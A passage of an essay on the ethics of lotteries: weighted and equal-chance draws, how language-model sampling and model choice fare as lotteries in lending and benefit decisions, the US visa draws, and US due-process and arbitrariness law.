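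Both defences are harder to apply to immigration, where states sometimes use lotteries to choose whom to admit. In *Lotteries and Immigration*, Al Hashmi examines two arguments for these lotteries, that they remove bias and that they are fair because every applicant has an equal chance, and concludes that lotteries are not ideal for either purpose.

### When one claim is stronger

Broome's weighted lottery gives the weaker claim a chance of winning, which many people find wrong. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give the medicine to the second person about once in a thousand draws. Hooker sees no unfairness in giving it to the person who would otherwise die.

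Piller agrees about the result but thinks the example is misleading, because a life is also a much greater benefit than a finger. He prefers cases in which the benefit is the same and only the claims differ. If Nora had worked 90 hours and Felix 10, Felix winning the seat would seem unfair to her. Piller thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea when the hours are 51 and 49.

He argues that Broome's theory can accept both judgements, because fairness applies to outcomes as well as to chances. Giving Nora the seat without a lottery deprives Felix of the chance that his claim deserves. Holding a lottery respects his claim, but he might win despite having the weaker claim. If the claims are nearly equal, Felix would lose a chance of almost one half without the lottery, and his winning would hardly be unfair to Nora. If his claim is much weaker, he would lose only a small chance, and his winning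 would be very unfair to her.

Which loss is worse is a matter for ethical judgement, and Piller doesn't offer a formula. A simple one can show what the judgement involves. Let *a* be the weaker claim's share of the total, so the gap between the two claims is *g* = 1 − 2*a*. Giving the seat to Nora costs Felix a chance of *a*. With the lottery, the weaker claim wins with probability *a*, and this outcome is worse than the alternative by *g*. If unfair outcomes count *λ* times as much as unfair chances, the lottery is fairer when

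*λ* × *a* × *g* < *a*, which means *g* < 1/*λ*.

If outcomes count twice as much as chances, the theatre should hold a lottery whenever the claims are closer than 75 to 25. It would draw lots at 51 to 49 and give Nora the seat at 90 to 10. If outcomes and chances count equally, it should hold a lottery however unequal the claims are, as long as both people have some claim.

Stone rejects weighted lotteries. One of his conditions for a just allocation is priority, which means satisfying claims in order of strength when there is not enough for everyone. A lottery is then used only to break ties, and Nora's two extra hours would decide the outcome.

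James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object to Broome, more practically, that it is almost impossible to measure claims accurately enough to set the weights. Nobody knows, for example, exactly how much stronger a claim to keep an arm is than a claim to keep a finger. Piller replies that measurement is sometimes easy, as with hours worked, and that where it isn't, there may be no exact answer, only a range of reasonable ones. For the arm and the finger, he would give the stronger claim a chance of between about 75 and 98 per cent. He suggests that one could pick a number from this range at random and use it as the weight. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this amounts to a single lottery that gives the stronger claim an 86.5 per cent chance, the middle of the range, so the extra draw does not avoid choosing an exact weight.

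Measurement errors also affect Stone's rule, and near a tie they do more damage than in a weighted lottery. Suppose the theatre's records show 51 hours for Nora and 49 for Felix, but the true figures are 48 and 52. Under Stone's rule, the error is certain to give the seat to the wrong person. In a weighted lottery, it raises Nora's chance from 48 to 51 per cent. A lottery therefore seems better when claims are close and uncertain, even for someone who would prefer the stronger claim to win if its strength were known.

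### When one group is larger

The American philosopher John Taurek started a long dispute in 1977 with an article asking whether the number of people one can save should count. In his example, David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek suggested tossing a coin, which would give all six the same chance of surviving.

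Some philosophers would instead weight the draw by the size of the groups. The options compare as follows:

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Bradley writes that the coin toss seems to rest on the principle that everyone should get the greatest chance of survival compatible with the same chance for everyone else. Letting all six die would also give them equal chances, but much worse ones. *Don't Count on Taurek* explains that Taurek denied any duty to save the larger group or to give it a better chance.

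Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, since all six have equal claims. But he thinks we should save the five anyway, because saving four more lives is important enough to override fairness. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position, on which tossing a coin has some moral value and may be right when the groups are close in size, but not when one group is much larger.

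Walden, in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, questions whether the coin is needed. Chance may already have determined who ended up in which group, and he argues that the fairness considerations that favour a coin toss also favour treating this initial arrangement as a kind of lottery. If any of the six could equally well have been the one who needed the whole supply, a policy of saving the five gave each of them a five in six chance of survival, which is better than a coin toss for everyone, including David. Saunders's example of the two children suggests the reply that, by the time the rescuer decides, David knows he is alone and the policy gives him no chance. Walden's argument is therefore strongest when chance really did determine people's places and they could have agreed on the policy before knowing their places.

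### When chance distributes a burden

All of these lotteries distribute something that people want. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis considers one that distributes punishment. He imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and try equally hard, but Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. The law puts Dee to death and gives Dum a short prison sentence, although they differ only in luck.

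Lewis could not find a good justification for this difference, so he tried an unusual one. Suppose the law sentenced everyone who attempted murder to the same risk of death that they had imposed on their victim. Someone who had created an 80 per cent risk would draw from ten straws, eight of them short, and die if they drew a short one. A court could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, in which the attacker dies if the stand-in for the victim does. It could also skip the re-enactment and use the crime itself as the draw, so that the attacker dies if the victim did. This is in effect the present system, in which attackers whose victims survive get a short prison sentence. Lewis concludes that the present system is just if and only if an open lottery over punishments would be.

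Lewis then sets out a debate about whether such a lottery treats equally guilty people equally. The defender argues that they all face the same odds, and that courts do not otherwise try to equalise suffering, for example by giving cheerful prisoners longer sentences than gloomy ones. The critic objects that some die and others go free, and that the court has gone out of its way to create that inequality. Equal treatment, on this view, must surely mean more than finding some description that fits what happens to everyone. The defender replies that people already accept lotteries as equal treatment when they distribute other benefits and burdens. Lewis thought that the defender was winning the argument but that the critic was probably right, and admitted that he did not understand why.

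Broome's theory suggests part of the answer. The theatre could give Nora and Felix equal outcomes only by wasting the seat, but a court can give Dee and Dum equal outcomes by sending both to prison for the same moderate term, the alternative Lewis uses for comparison. The lottery therefore creates an inequality the court could easily avoid. Lewis notes that people also draw lots for things they could divide only at a significant cost, and prison does cost more than drawing straws and hanging whoever loses. But saving money seems a poor reason to decide by lot whether someone dies.

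Pomona College's course notes on Lewis make a related comparison with voting. No one thinks a lottery that let 60 per cent of the population vote would satisfy an equal right to vote. One student suggested that the difference might be scarcity, since there are enough votes for everyone.

Piller describes a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. The students have equal claims to proper marking and get equal treatment, so the teacher is perfectly fair by Broome's comparative standard. Piller accepts this but thinks the teacher still wrongs the students, because the teacher owes each of them proper marking. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, takes such problems as a reason to reject a purely comparative account of fairness. Whether we call the dice unfair or only unjust, the teacher is wrong to use them, even with equal odds for everyone, because the teacher could have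 satisfied every student's claim.

### What makes the draw itself fair

In 1940 and 1970, critics challenged the lottery that selected Americans for military service. The organisers had apparently not mixed the lots properly, and the birth dates came out in clusters that would have been extremely unlikely with thorough mixing. Wasserman reports that no one seems to have suspected that this was intentional or that it favoured any identifiable group. He takes up the social theorist Jon Elster's question of whether the draft was unfair.

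Saunders's account implies that it was not. He thinks a lottery is fair if the participants have no good reason to think one result more likely than another. A coin that has already landed under someone's hand will do, and so will a biased coin if the person calling doesn't know which way it is biased. A balanced coin is still preferable because it removes the suspicion that somebody did know. Spiekermann's stricter condition, that the loser could easily have won, rules out many lotteries that rest only on ignorance. Henning also thinks people would sympathise with a loser who later learned that the coin had been heavily biased. Stone, in *Lotteries and Probability Theory*, argues that lotteries help people make decisions only if probability is a logical relation, rather than a frequency, a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief.

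These disagreements rarely matter when the draw is well mixed. They become important when someone later finds a flaw, or when a procedure looks random only because nobody has studied it.

The defenders of lotteries agree on some conditions for a fair one and dispute others:

1. **Scarcity.** There is not enough of the good for everyone with a claim, and dividing it would destroy its value or cost too much. Broome and Saunders both start from such cases.
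2. **Equal or close claims.** Stone and Hooker would give the good to whoever has the stronger claim, and so would use a lottery only for ties. Broome would also use one when claims are nearly equal.
3. **Chances that match the claims.** This is central for Broome, and Saunders requires equal chances for equal claims. The aim of excluding bad reasons does not by itself require either, as the birthday example shows.
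4. **A draw that no one can steer.** If the organiser or a participant can influence the result or predict it, bad reasons can return. Whether real chance is necessary, or ignorance is enough, remains in dispute.
5. **A reason for using a lottery.** Henning defines a lottery as a procedure designed to produce particular chances, because otherwise any way of allocating goods would count as one. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, adds that fair treatment depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good and cannot be seen in the final allocation.

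A procedure can meet the last condition without special equipment. Saunders thinks "first come, first served" often works as a lottery, because being first is seldom a merit and people accept the rule assuming it gives everyone a roughly equal chance. If the theatre adopted the rule for that reason, and Nora and Felix were equally likely to arrive first, the theatre would be holding such a lottery. If the manager forgot about the seat and Nora happened to sit in it, the theatre would have given Felix no such consideration, even if his chance had been exactly one half.

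## Whether a sampled output or a model choice counts as a fair lottery

Nobody designed either bank's procedure as a lottery, and each would have to meet the conditions for a fair one before the bank could defend itself by saying that Joan took part in a lottery and lost. The banks could point out that her odds were better than most lotteries offer, since the first gave her a 70 per cent chance of approval and 70 per cent of the models that the second might have used would have approved her.

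### Scarcity and eligibility

A lottery makes sense when there is not enough of something for everyone. A bank can normally lend to everyone it expects to repay, so approving Joan would not mean refusing anybody else. The bank has to judge whether she will repay, which doesn't depend on who else applied. Joan is in much the same position as the students in Piller's example whose teacher marks essays by throwing dice, since the bank could have assessed every file properly.

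Most residence permits work the same way, since an office can usually grant one to every applicant who meets the legal criteria. Jain and colleagues distinguish a right, which settles by itself what its holder should get, from a claim, which has to be weighed against other people's claims. Someone who meets the criteria for a permit has something closer to a right, and a 70 per cent chance of getting one does not satisfy it.

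Other decisions do involve scarcity. An employer may have ten interview slots, and a government may limit how many visas it issues each year. Jain and colleagues think that some claims arise only in such situations. The best candidate for a job has no claim on a company without vacancies, but may have one when a vacancy opens. A lottery could be fair in these cases if it also met the other conditions.

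### Whether the odds follow the strength of claims

In Broome's theory, people with stronger claims should get higher chances. Joan's 0.7 chance depends partly on how likely the model is to begin its reasoning with her new job and partly on the temperature, so it does not measure how strong her claim is.

Suppose the model decides in a single token, and another applicant, Martin, has a favourable probability of 0.3 at a temperature of 1. Dividing the scores by *T* raises the odds of approval to the power 1/*T*. Joan's odds are 7 to 3 and Martin's are 3 to 7, which gives:

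| Temperature | Joan's chance | Martin's chance | Joan's chance divided by Martin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 1.5 |

Joan has a better chance than Martin at every temperature, but her advantage more than triples between the highest temperature and the lowest, although nothing about either of them has changed. If the ratio of their chances at one of these temperatures matched the relative strength of their claims, it would be a coincidence.

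### Language models as coin-tossers

The bank could try to fix this by telling the model to judge the strength of each applicant's claim and approve the applicant with a matching probability, but experiments suggest this would fail.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. Swapping the two probabilities changed its answer to B, so the instruction had an effect. When they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, the model correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent. A weighted lottery is meant to give the applicant with the weaker claim some chance, but a bank that relied on such a model would always approve the applicant with a claim of 0.7 and never the one with 0.3.

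The decoder's random number is not to blame. By the time the decoder uses it, the model has already scored one token far above the others. With a gap of 14 between the top two scores, which is within the range that Jang and colleagues measured, the odds at a temperature of 1 are *e*¹⁴ to 1, or about 1.2 million to 1. To turn them into 70 to 30, one would need

*T* = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 16.5,

and OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2.

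Training models to follow instructions seems to make them worse at assigning the right probabilities. Jang and colleagues measured the share of probability that a model put in the wrong place, from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training, that share rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 after it.

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told several of Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not guess which were unguarded. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0 per cent of the time, B 29.7 per cent, A 0.2 per cent and D 0.1 per cent. An attacker who noticed this and always attacked D would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against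 a fair draw.

The bias also changes with details that should not matter. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common choice was "up", but when they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common choices became "left" and "right". *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models, when asked to toss a coin, gave nearly even results in one language and almost always the same answer in another. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) warns that such biases could make tie-breaks unfair. However, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) mentions findings that the most capable models can approximate a distribution they are given.

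Supplying a random number from outside the model solves most of the problem. Gu and colleagues gave models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a choice, and all but the smallest models tested did this well for simple lists. Letting the model write its own code was less reliable. The code usually called a standard random-number function without setting a seed, and its environment apparently reset the seed each time, so the choice was always the same. An office that wants a fair draw would do better to use a short, properly seeded program instead of the model.

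Joan's bank asks its model for a decision, not for a random choice, so these experiments are only indirectly relevant to her case. They do show, though, that how often a model gives an answer can differ greatly from the probability it would state if asked. The bank therefore can't assume that an approval rate of 70 per cent reflects a judgement that Joan's claim has a strength of 0.7.

### Who can steer the draw

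An employee who dislikes Joan could rerun her file after an approval and keep only a refusal. The chance of at least one refusal in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If Martin is the employee's friend, five runs give the same chance of at least one approval. In both cases the file would contain one ordinary-looking output. Stone values lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of decisions, but staff who can secretly repeat a draw can still act on those reasons.

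The bank could prevent this by counting only the first run and having the software record any later runs. It would also have to control the settings, because someone who changes the temperature, the wording of the prompt or the order of the permitted answers can change who gets a loan while appearing to do routine maintenance.

### A model fixed before anyone applied

Nobody can get a different answer from the second bank's model by running it again. But when Joan applied, that model was already certain to refuse her, so it isn't obvious that she ever had a chance.

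Saunders might not object, because Joan knew nothing about the model. For her, the choice was like his example of a coin that has already landed but is still hidden under someone's hand. Spiekermann requires that the loser could easily have won, and most of the equally good models would have approved Joan. By these two standards, choosing a model is closer to a fair draw than one might expect.

Choosing a seed stops being a fair lottery once somebody can learn or guess the result. After her first refusal, Joan has good reason to expect the same answer to every later application. The developer could have learned the results even earlier by trying several seeds on a list of known applicants before picking one. Some people also face poor odds whichever seed the developer picks. Nearly every model trained on the data in Creel and Hellman's example might reject Williams College graduates, so changing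 the seed would give them no real chance.

### The proposal to randomise on purpose

Jain and colleagues think that institutions which use machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often hold real lotteries. They argue, following Broome, that a lottery gives something to people whose claims would otherwise count for nothing. They also argue that predictions are uncertain, and that a fixed ranking repeatedly imposes its mistakes on the same people. In one widely used dataset for predicting income, 95 per cent of people have recorded features that match those of both high and low earners, so no model could reliably tell the two groups apart from those features.

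Their formal version has *n* people and *k* places, and gives each person *i* a claim *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1. An iterative weighted selection fills the places one at a time. In each round, every person still waiting has a probability *w*ᵢ of being the one selected, and these probabilities add up to 1. The selection is fair, in their sense, if two conditions hold in every round:

- **Order:** if *c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ, then *w*ᵢ > *w*ⱼ.
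- **No exclusion:** if *c*ᵢ > 0, then *w*ᵢ > 0.

Giving the places to the *k* strongest claims violates both conditions, because everyone below the cut-off has the same probability of zero. An unweighted lottery violates the order condition. Jain and colleagues satisfy both conditions by applying Broome's proportional rule in each round, where *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s claim divided by the sum of the claims of everyone not yet selected.

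Suppose Amara, Ben and Clara apply for one place on a training course, and their claims have strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to 1.6, so Amara's chance is 0.8/1.6 = 50 per cent, Ben's is 37.5 per cent and Clara's is 12.5 per cent. Amara is four times as likely as Clara to get the place because her claim is four times as strong.

With two places, the proportions change. If Amara wins the first, Ben has a 0.6/0.8 = 75 per cent chance of the second and Clara 25 per cent. Across all possible first winners, Amara has an 87 per cent chance of getting a place, Ben 80 per cent and Clara 32.5 per cent. Amara is now less than three times as likely as Clara to get a place. The rule therefore matches Broome's proportions exactly within each round, but not over the whole selection.

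The two conditions are also weaker than they look. Chances of 98, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent for Amara, Ben and Clara would satisfy both, although this is hardly different from giving Amara the place. Neither condition requires equal chances for people with equal claims, even though equal claims are the clearest case for a lottery. The proportional rule avoids both problems, so most of the fairness comes from that rule rather than from the conditions.

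Jain and colleagues accept Hooker's objection to lotteries between very unequal claims. They therefore allow a partial lottery, in which some places go to the people with the strongest claims and only people near the cut-off enter the draw. For the single place on the course, the draw might include only Amara and Ben, with Amara having a 57 per cent chance and Ben 43 per cent.

### When nobody knows the claims

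In practice an institution can only estimate how strong each person's claim is. Jain and colleagues test their ideas on Swiss records from 2003, covering about 78,000 unemployed people who had received no help such as job training. They assume that the strongest claims belong to those who would stay unemployed for at least a year without help, as 44 per cent of these people did, and that there are places for a quarter of the whole group. Averaged over three types of model, 63.3 per cent of the quarter with the highest predicted risk did stay unemployed that long, only 19 percentage points more than if the quarter had been chosen at random.

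One of their lotteries uses disagreement between models. They trained 11 models of the same type on different halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter gets a place. The rest of the places go by weighted lottery, and each person's weight is the share of models that put them in the top quarter. This share is what Joan's favourable probability measures for the second bank, so here it becomes a number of tickets. The table compares this lottery with one of the same size among people close to the cut-off:

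| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Right without a lottery | Right with lottery by model votes | Right with lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With random forests, the institution could fill almost a third of the places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points. Decision trees gave such different results that nearly three-quarters of the places went into the draw, and the loss was 1.4 points.

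Voting among the models does not reveal every mistake. In the Swiss data, all the models predicted with equal confidence that one person would stay unemployed and that another would not, and both predictions were wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore also try a lottery among the fifth of people who least resemble the training data. It redistributed only 1 to 3 per cent of the places and reduced performance by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

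They suggest that the accuracy lost in a lottery may be illusory, because the ranking was never as certain as it looked. This is partly right, but the Swiss losses, though small, are measured against actual outcomes and appear with every type of model. Uncertainty alone also doesn't favour a lottery. If the best estimates are 0.8 for Amara and 0.6 for Ben, choosing Amara is still more likely to satisfy the stronger claim. The argument for a lottery is much stronger when many institutions, or the same one year after year, rely on the same estimate, because if that estimate is wrong, Ben will lose every time. In the simulations described earlier, lotteries reduced accuracy slightly and systemic exclusion much more.

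### Why sampling noise is no substitute

The sampling noise in the first bank's language model does not provide the randomness that Jain and colleagues want, for the same reasons they give against relying on the inconsistency of human decision-makers. Judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own past decisions about similar ones. This inconsistency may give everybody a chance, but Jain and colleagues argue that nothing makes these chances match people's claims, and that social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

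Sampling would be a poor lottery even if the probabilities were perfect. Suppose a model runs once on each application for the training course, and its favourable probabilities happen to equal the claims of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Each run deals with one file and takes no account of the number of places. The chance that it accepts exactly one of the three people is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.368.

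So almost two times in three, the organisers get too many people or nobody. If they repeat the process until it accepts exactly one person, Amara's chance is 0.256/0.368, or about 70 per cent, Ben's is 26 per cent and Clara's is 4 per cent. Clara's chance is about a third of the 12.5 per cent that the proportional rule would give her, and the organisers would probably never notice.

To run an explicit lottery, an institution must decide what counts as a claim, how many tickets each claim gets and how many places there are, and people can then argue about those decisions. A bank that leaves its model at the default temperature has decided none of this, so its sampling fails Henning's test, which requires a lottery to be a procedure designed to produce particular chances.

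### The diversity visa draw of 2012

The United States offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that have sent few recent immigrants. The law requires the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order". In May 2011 the department published the results of the draw for 2012, and about 22,000 people learned they had won. Less than two weeks later it cancelled the results because a programming error had made the computer pick more than 90 per cent of the winners from the first two days of a 30-day registration period. Some of the winners sued, but in *Smirnov v. Clinton* a federal court upheld the cancellation, and the department held a new draw.

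Nobody meant to favour early applicants, and someone who registered in the third week could not have known that their entry was probably hopeless. The draw may therefore have been fair on Saunders's account. The department and the court applied a stricter standard, under which a result is not random just because nobody planned it. This seems the better standard for a public office, because people who learn about such a flaw afterwards have good reason to feel that they never took part.

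The department could also recognise the error because it knew what a correct draw should look like. If registrations had arrived evenly, the first two days would have supplied about 7 per cent of the winners. Joan's bank has no such benchmark, because nobody decided what her chance of a favourable outcome should be. If a software update lowered that chance from 0.7 to 0.4, nobody could say that the lottery had malfunctioned.

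### H-1B visas and wages

American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign workers temporarily for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and employers usually ask for more. The government used to choose among the registrations at random. Since 2024, it has counted each worker once, however many employers register them, so extra registrations no longer improve a worker's chances.

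The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced equal chances with weighted ones. A worker enters the pool one to four times, depending on which of four official wage levels the offered salary reaches for that occupation and area. Since each worker can win only once, the process is the iterative weighted selection of Jain and colleagues, with claims in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1.

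As with the two places on the training course, four times the entries give less than four times the chance. If equal numbers of workers applied at each level and 40 per cent of all applicants won, the chances from the lowest level to the highest would be about 19, 35, 48 and 58 per cent. A worker at the highest level would therefore be about three times as likely to win as one at the lowest.

The first weighted draw ended by 31 March 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that 17.7 per cent of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level and that the number of registrations had fallen by 38.5 per cent to 211,600. The weighting probably discouraged some employers from registering, but a separate $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas may have done so too. A federal judge did not strike down the fee until June, according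 to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*.

The weights probably don't measure claims. The Department of Homeland Security defends them mainly as a way to encourage employers to offer higher wages and to serve Congress's purposes in creating the visa. These are reasons to prefer some workers, but the government doesn't owe a worker a visa because an employer offered a high salary. In Broome's terms, the draw distributes chances according to expected benefit, and fairness would require some other basis. But anyone can see these weights and object to them, while Joan can't do this in her own case.

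Opponents have also questioned whether the law permits such weights. An earlier rule would have replaced the lottery with selection by wage level. According to American Immigration Council's *Lawsuits Challenge Change to H-1B Lottery Selection*, its opponents argued that the law requires the government to deal with petitions "in the order in which petitions are filed". A judge struck that rule down because the acting secretary who issued it did not lawfully hold the post, according to the law firm Fragomen, so the ruling did not settle whether the law allows selection by wage. When the government proposed the weighted version, one immigration lawyer said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Lottery Proposal Tests Authority to Pick Visa Winners* that the government had no authority to run such a lottery.

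The weighted rule nevertheless took effect on 27 February 2026, and Hindustan Times' *H-1B lottery changes from October 1* (2026) reports that weighted selection begins with the visa year starting on 1 October. A proposed Labor Department rule, which reached federal review by November, would raise the wage benchmarks at all four levels, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). A worker whose salary stayed the same could then drop a level and lose an entry.

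### What people think of randomising

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who do small paid tasks online. The researchers explained that equally good models can disagree about a person, checked that the participants had understood, and gave each participant one of eight scenarios. Participants rated the fairness of a model before and after learning that another, equally good model would decide some cases differently. They then considered six ways to settle those cases: keep the original model's answer, choose at random, train a more complex model, ask a human expert, always give the favourable outcome, or always give the unfavourable one.

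Asking a human expert was the most popular option, and choosing at random was the least popular. Participants also strongly disliked keeping the original model's answer, which is what the second bank does. Preferences varied with the stakes and whether the scenario involved a reward or a punishment. Learning about the disagreement made participants more likely to think the outcomes might be unfair, but not more likely to think it was wrong to use the model at all.

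An employer or public office that uses a lottery applicants consider insulting may lose their trust, and part of the case for drawing lots is that losers can accept the result. But the survey does not show that lotteries are unfair. Participants judged a random outcome in cases where two models disagreed, not a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. They may also have assumed that each case had a right answer that an expert could find. If so, they were treating the decisions as questions of eligibility, and most defenders of lotteries would agree that chance should not decide those.

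The preference for experts has a similar limitation, because in a survey an expert is free and always available. Meyer and colleagues point out that when a real system declines to decide, the applicant often gets the unfavourable outcome, so a loan application on which the models disagree may be refused without any expert seeing it. Even if an expert reads Joan's file, a different expert might have reached the opposite decision.

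## What due process and the rule against arbitrary decisions require

Joan's refusal isn't unlawful just because it didn't come from a fair lottery. Two American legal doctrines deal with badly made official decisions. Under procedural due process, a court asks whether the government followed an adequate procedure before taking something away from someone. Under the rule against "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, a court asks whether an agency had a rational basis for what it did.

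Neither due process nor the rule against arbitrary decisions would help Joan, even if her bank were American. The due process clauses of the US Constitution bind governments, and the rule against arbitrary decisions, which is part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, binds federal agencies. Neither generally applies to private lenders or employers. They have to obey laws against discrimination, and lenders have to give refused applicants the main reasons, but no general rule requires a company's decisions to be rational. The law is therefore close to Creel and Hellman's view that one company's arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody.

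### Two separate tests

The two doctrines are easy to confuse because people call both kinds of failure "arbitrary":

| | Procedural due process | Review for arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments | Administrative Procedure Act |
| Applies to | Federal, state and local government | Federal agencies |
| Protects against | Loss of life, liberty or property without an adequate procedure | Agency action without a rational explanation |
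| Usual result if the government loses | It must offer a better procedure, such as a hearing | The court cancels the decision and the agency must reconsider |

A decision can pass one test and fail the other. An agency might give someone a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal, and then apply a rule that makes no sense. Or it might apply a sensible rule but never let the person point out that the agency has the wrong file.

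Due process also does not protect many applicants. In Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), a case about a teacher whose contract a university did not renew, the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it. Someone who already receives a benefit under fixed legal criteria usually has such a claim, while someone who asks for a favour that officials are free to refuse usually does not. The Court also said in Landon v. Plasencia (1982) that a foreigner seeking to enter the country for the first time has no constitutional rights regarding the application, although a returning permanent resident does.

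Due process may not apply at all to decisions that the rules leave largely to discretion, where a model's answer is likely to vary most from run to run. A person has a strong entitlement when the rules settle the case, but the model then has little room to change its answer.

### Weighing the risk of error

Tom Reyes, another invented person, receives a disability benefit that he is legally entitled to. The agency reviews his case with a language model and uses a single run to decide whether his payments continue. The probability that a run produces a favourable result for him is 0.7.

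The Supreme Court's test for adequate procedure comes from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about Social Security disability benefits. An agency stopped George Eldridge's payments after considering his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He could reply in writing beforehand but could have a hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors: his interest in the payments; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped.

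The Court thought Eldridge's interest in the payments was weaker than that of someone on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on being poor, and he would get back pay if he eventually won. It accepted that the wait could still cause serious hardship. The same would be true for Tom.

On the risk of error, the Court reasoned that disability decisions rest mainly on medical reports, so letting Eldridge speak in person would add little. Tom could make a much better argument, because one run has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly stopping his payments, and that chance would fall to about 8 per cent if the agency ran his file eleven times and followed the majority.

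The government's interest in Eldridge's case was in avoiding the expense of holding many more hearings and of paying people who would turn out to be ineligible while they waited for one. Running a model ten more times would be far cheaper and much faster than holding a hearing, so the test seems to favour requiring more than one run, although this goes well beyond the hearings and notices that courts usually consider.

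More runs would not help everyone, however. Suppose another recipient is just as entitled as Tom but has only a 0.3 probability of a favourable output. One run would wrongly stop that person's payments 70 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven runs would do so 92 per cent of the time. The agency would need a different safeguard for this person, such as having an official read the file.

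A bigger difficulty for Tom is that the Court looks at the risk of error in cases generally, not in exceptional ones, and this can matter a lot. In Mathews, the agency's decisions were overturned 3.3 or 58.6 per cent of the time, depending on how one counted. The higher figure covered only people who had appealed after an unsuccessful request for reconsideration. The Court said that such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

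A sampled system would produce the same kind of dispute. Suppose 10,000 people are all entitled to a benefit, and 1,000 of them have a 0.5 probability of a favourable decision on any run, while the rest have a probability of 1. Deciding each case with one run would wrongly stop about 500 people's payments. The agency could correctly say that it makes mistakes in about 5 per cent of cases, and a lawyer for the 1,000 could correctly say that it makes mistakes in about half of theirs. The lawyer's best argument would be that the agency can find the close cases in advance by running each file several times, so it can add a safeguard for those people without changing the procedure for the other 9,000.

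### Eligibility by coin flip

Review for arbitrariness addresses chance more directly. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), a case about a man the government wanted to deport, Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court and said what it would do if an agency flipped coins.

Joel Judulang moved from the Philippines to the United States in 1974, when he was eight, and lived there lawfully from then on. In 1988 he took part in a fight in which another person shot and killed someone. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and received a suspended sentence. In 2005, after he pleaded guilty to a theft, the government began to deport him based on the manslaughter conviction.

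Judulang wanted to apply for a waiver that let some long-term residents stay. Officials deciding whether to grant it would consider the seriousness of the crime, signs of rehabilitation, family ties and similar factors. But they never considered these factors in Judulang's case, because the Board of Immigration Appeals decided that he could not apply.

The law had one list of grounds for refusing people entry and another for deporting them. Congress had written the waiver for people refused entry, and the Board had extended it to some people facing deportation. They could apply only if the ground for deporting them covered substantially the same crimes as a ground for refusing entry. If it didn't, they couldn't apply, even if their own crime fell under grounds on both lists.

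Judulang's crime, manslaughter, was on both lists. The government charged him under the deportation ground for crimes of violence, and the closest ground on the other list was for crimes involving "moral turpitude", which also included manslaughter. But the first ground included simple assault, minor burglary and unauthorised use of a vehicle, and the second did not. Judulang therefore lost his chance of a waiver because of differences between the lists that had nothing to do with his conviction. In another case, the Board turned someone down because the deportation ground covered too few crimes to match, rather than too many.

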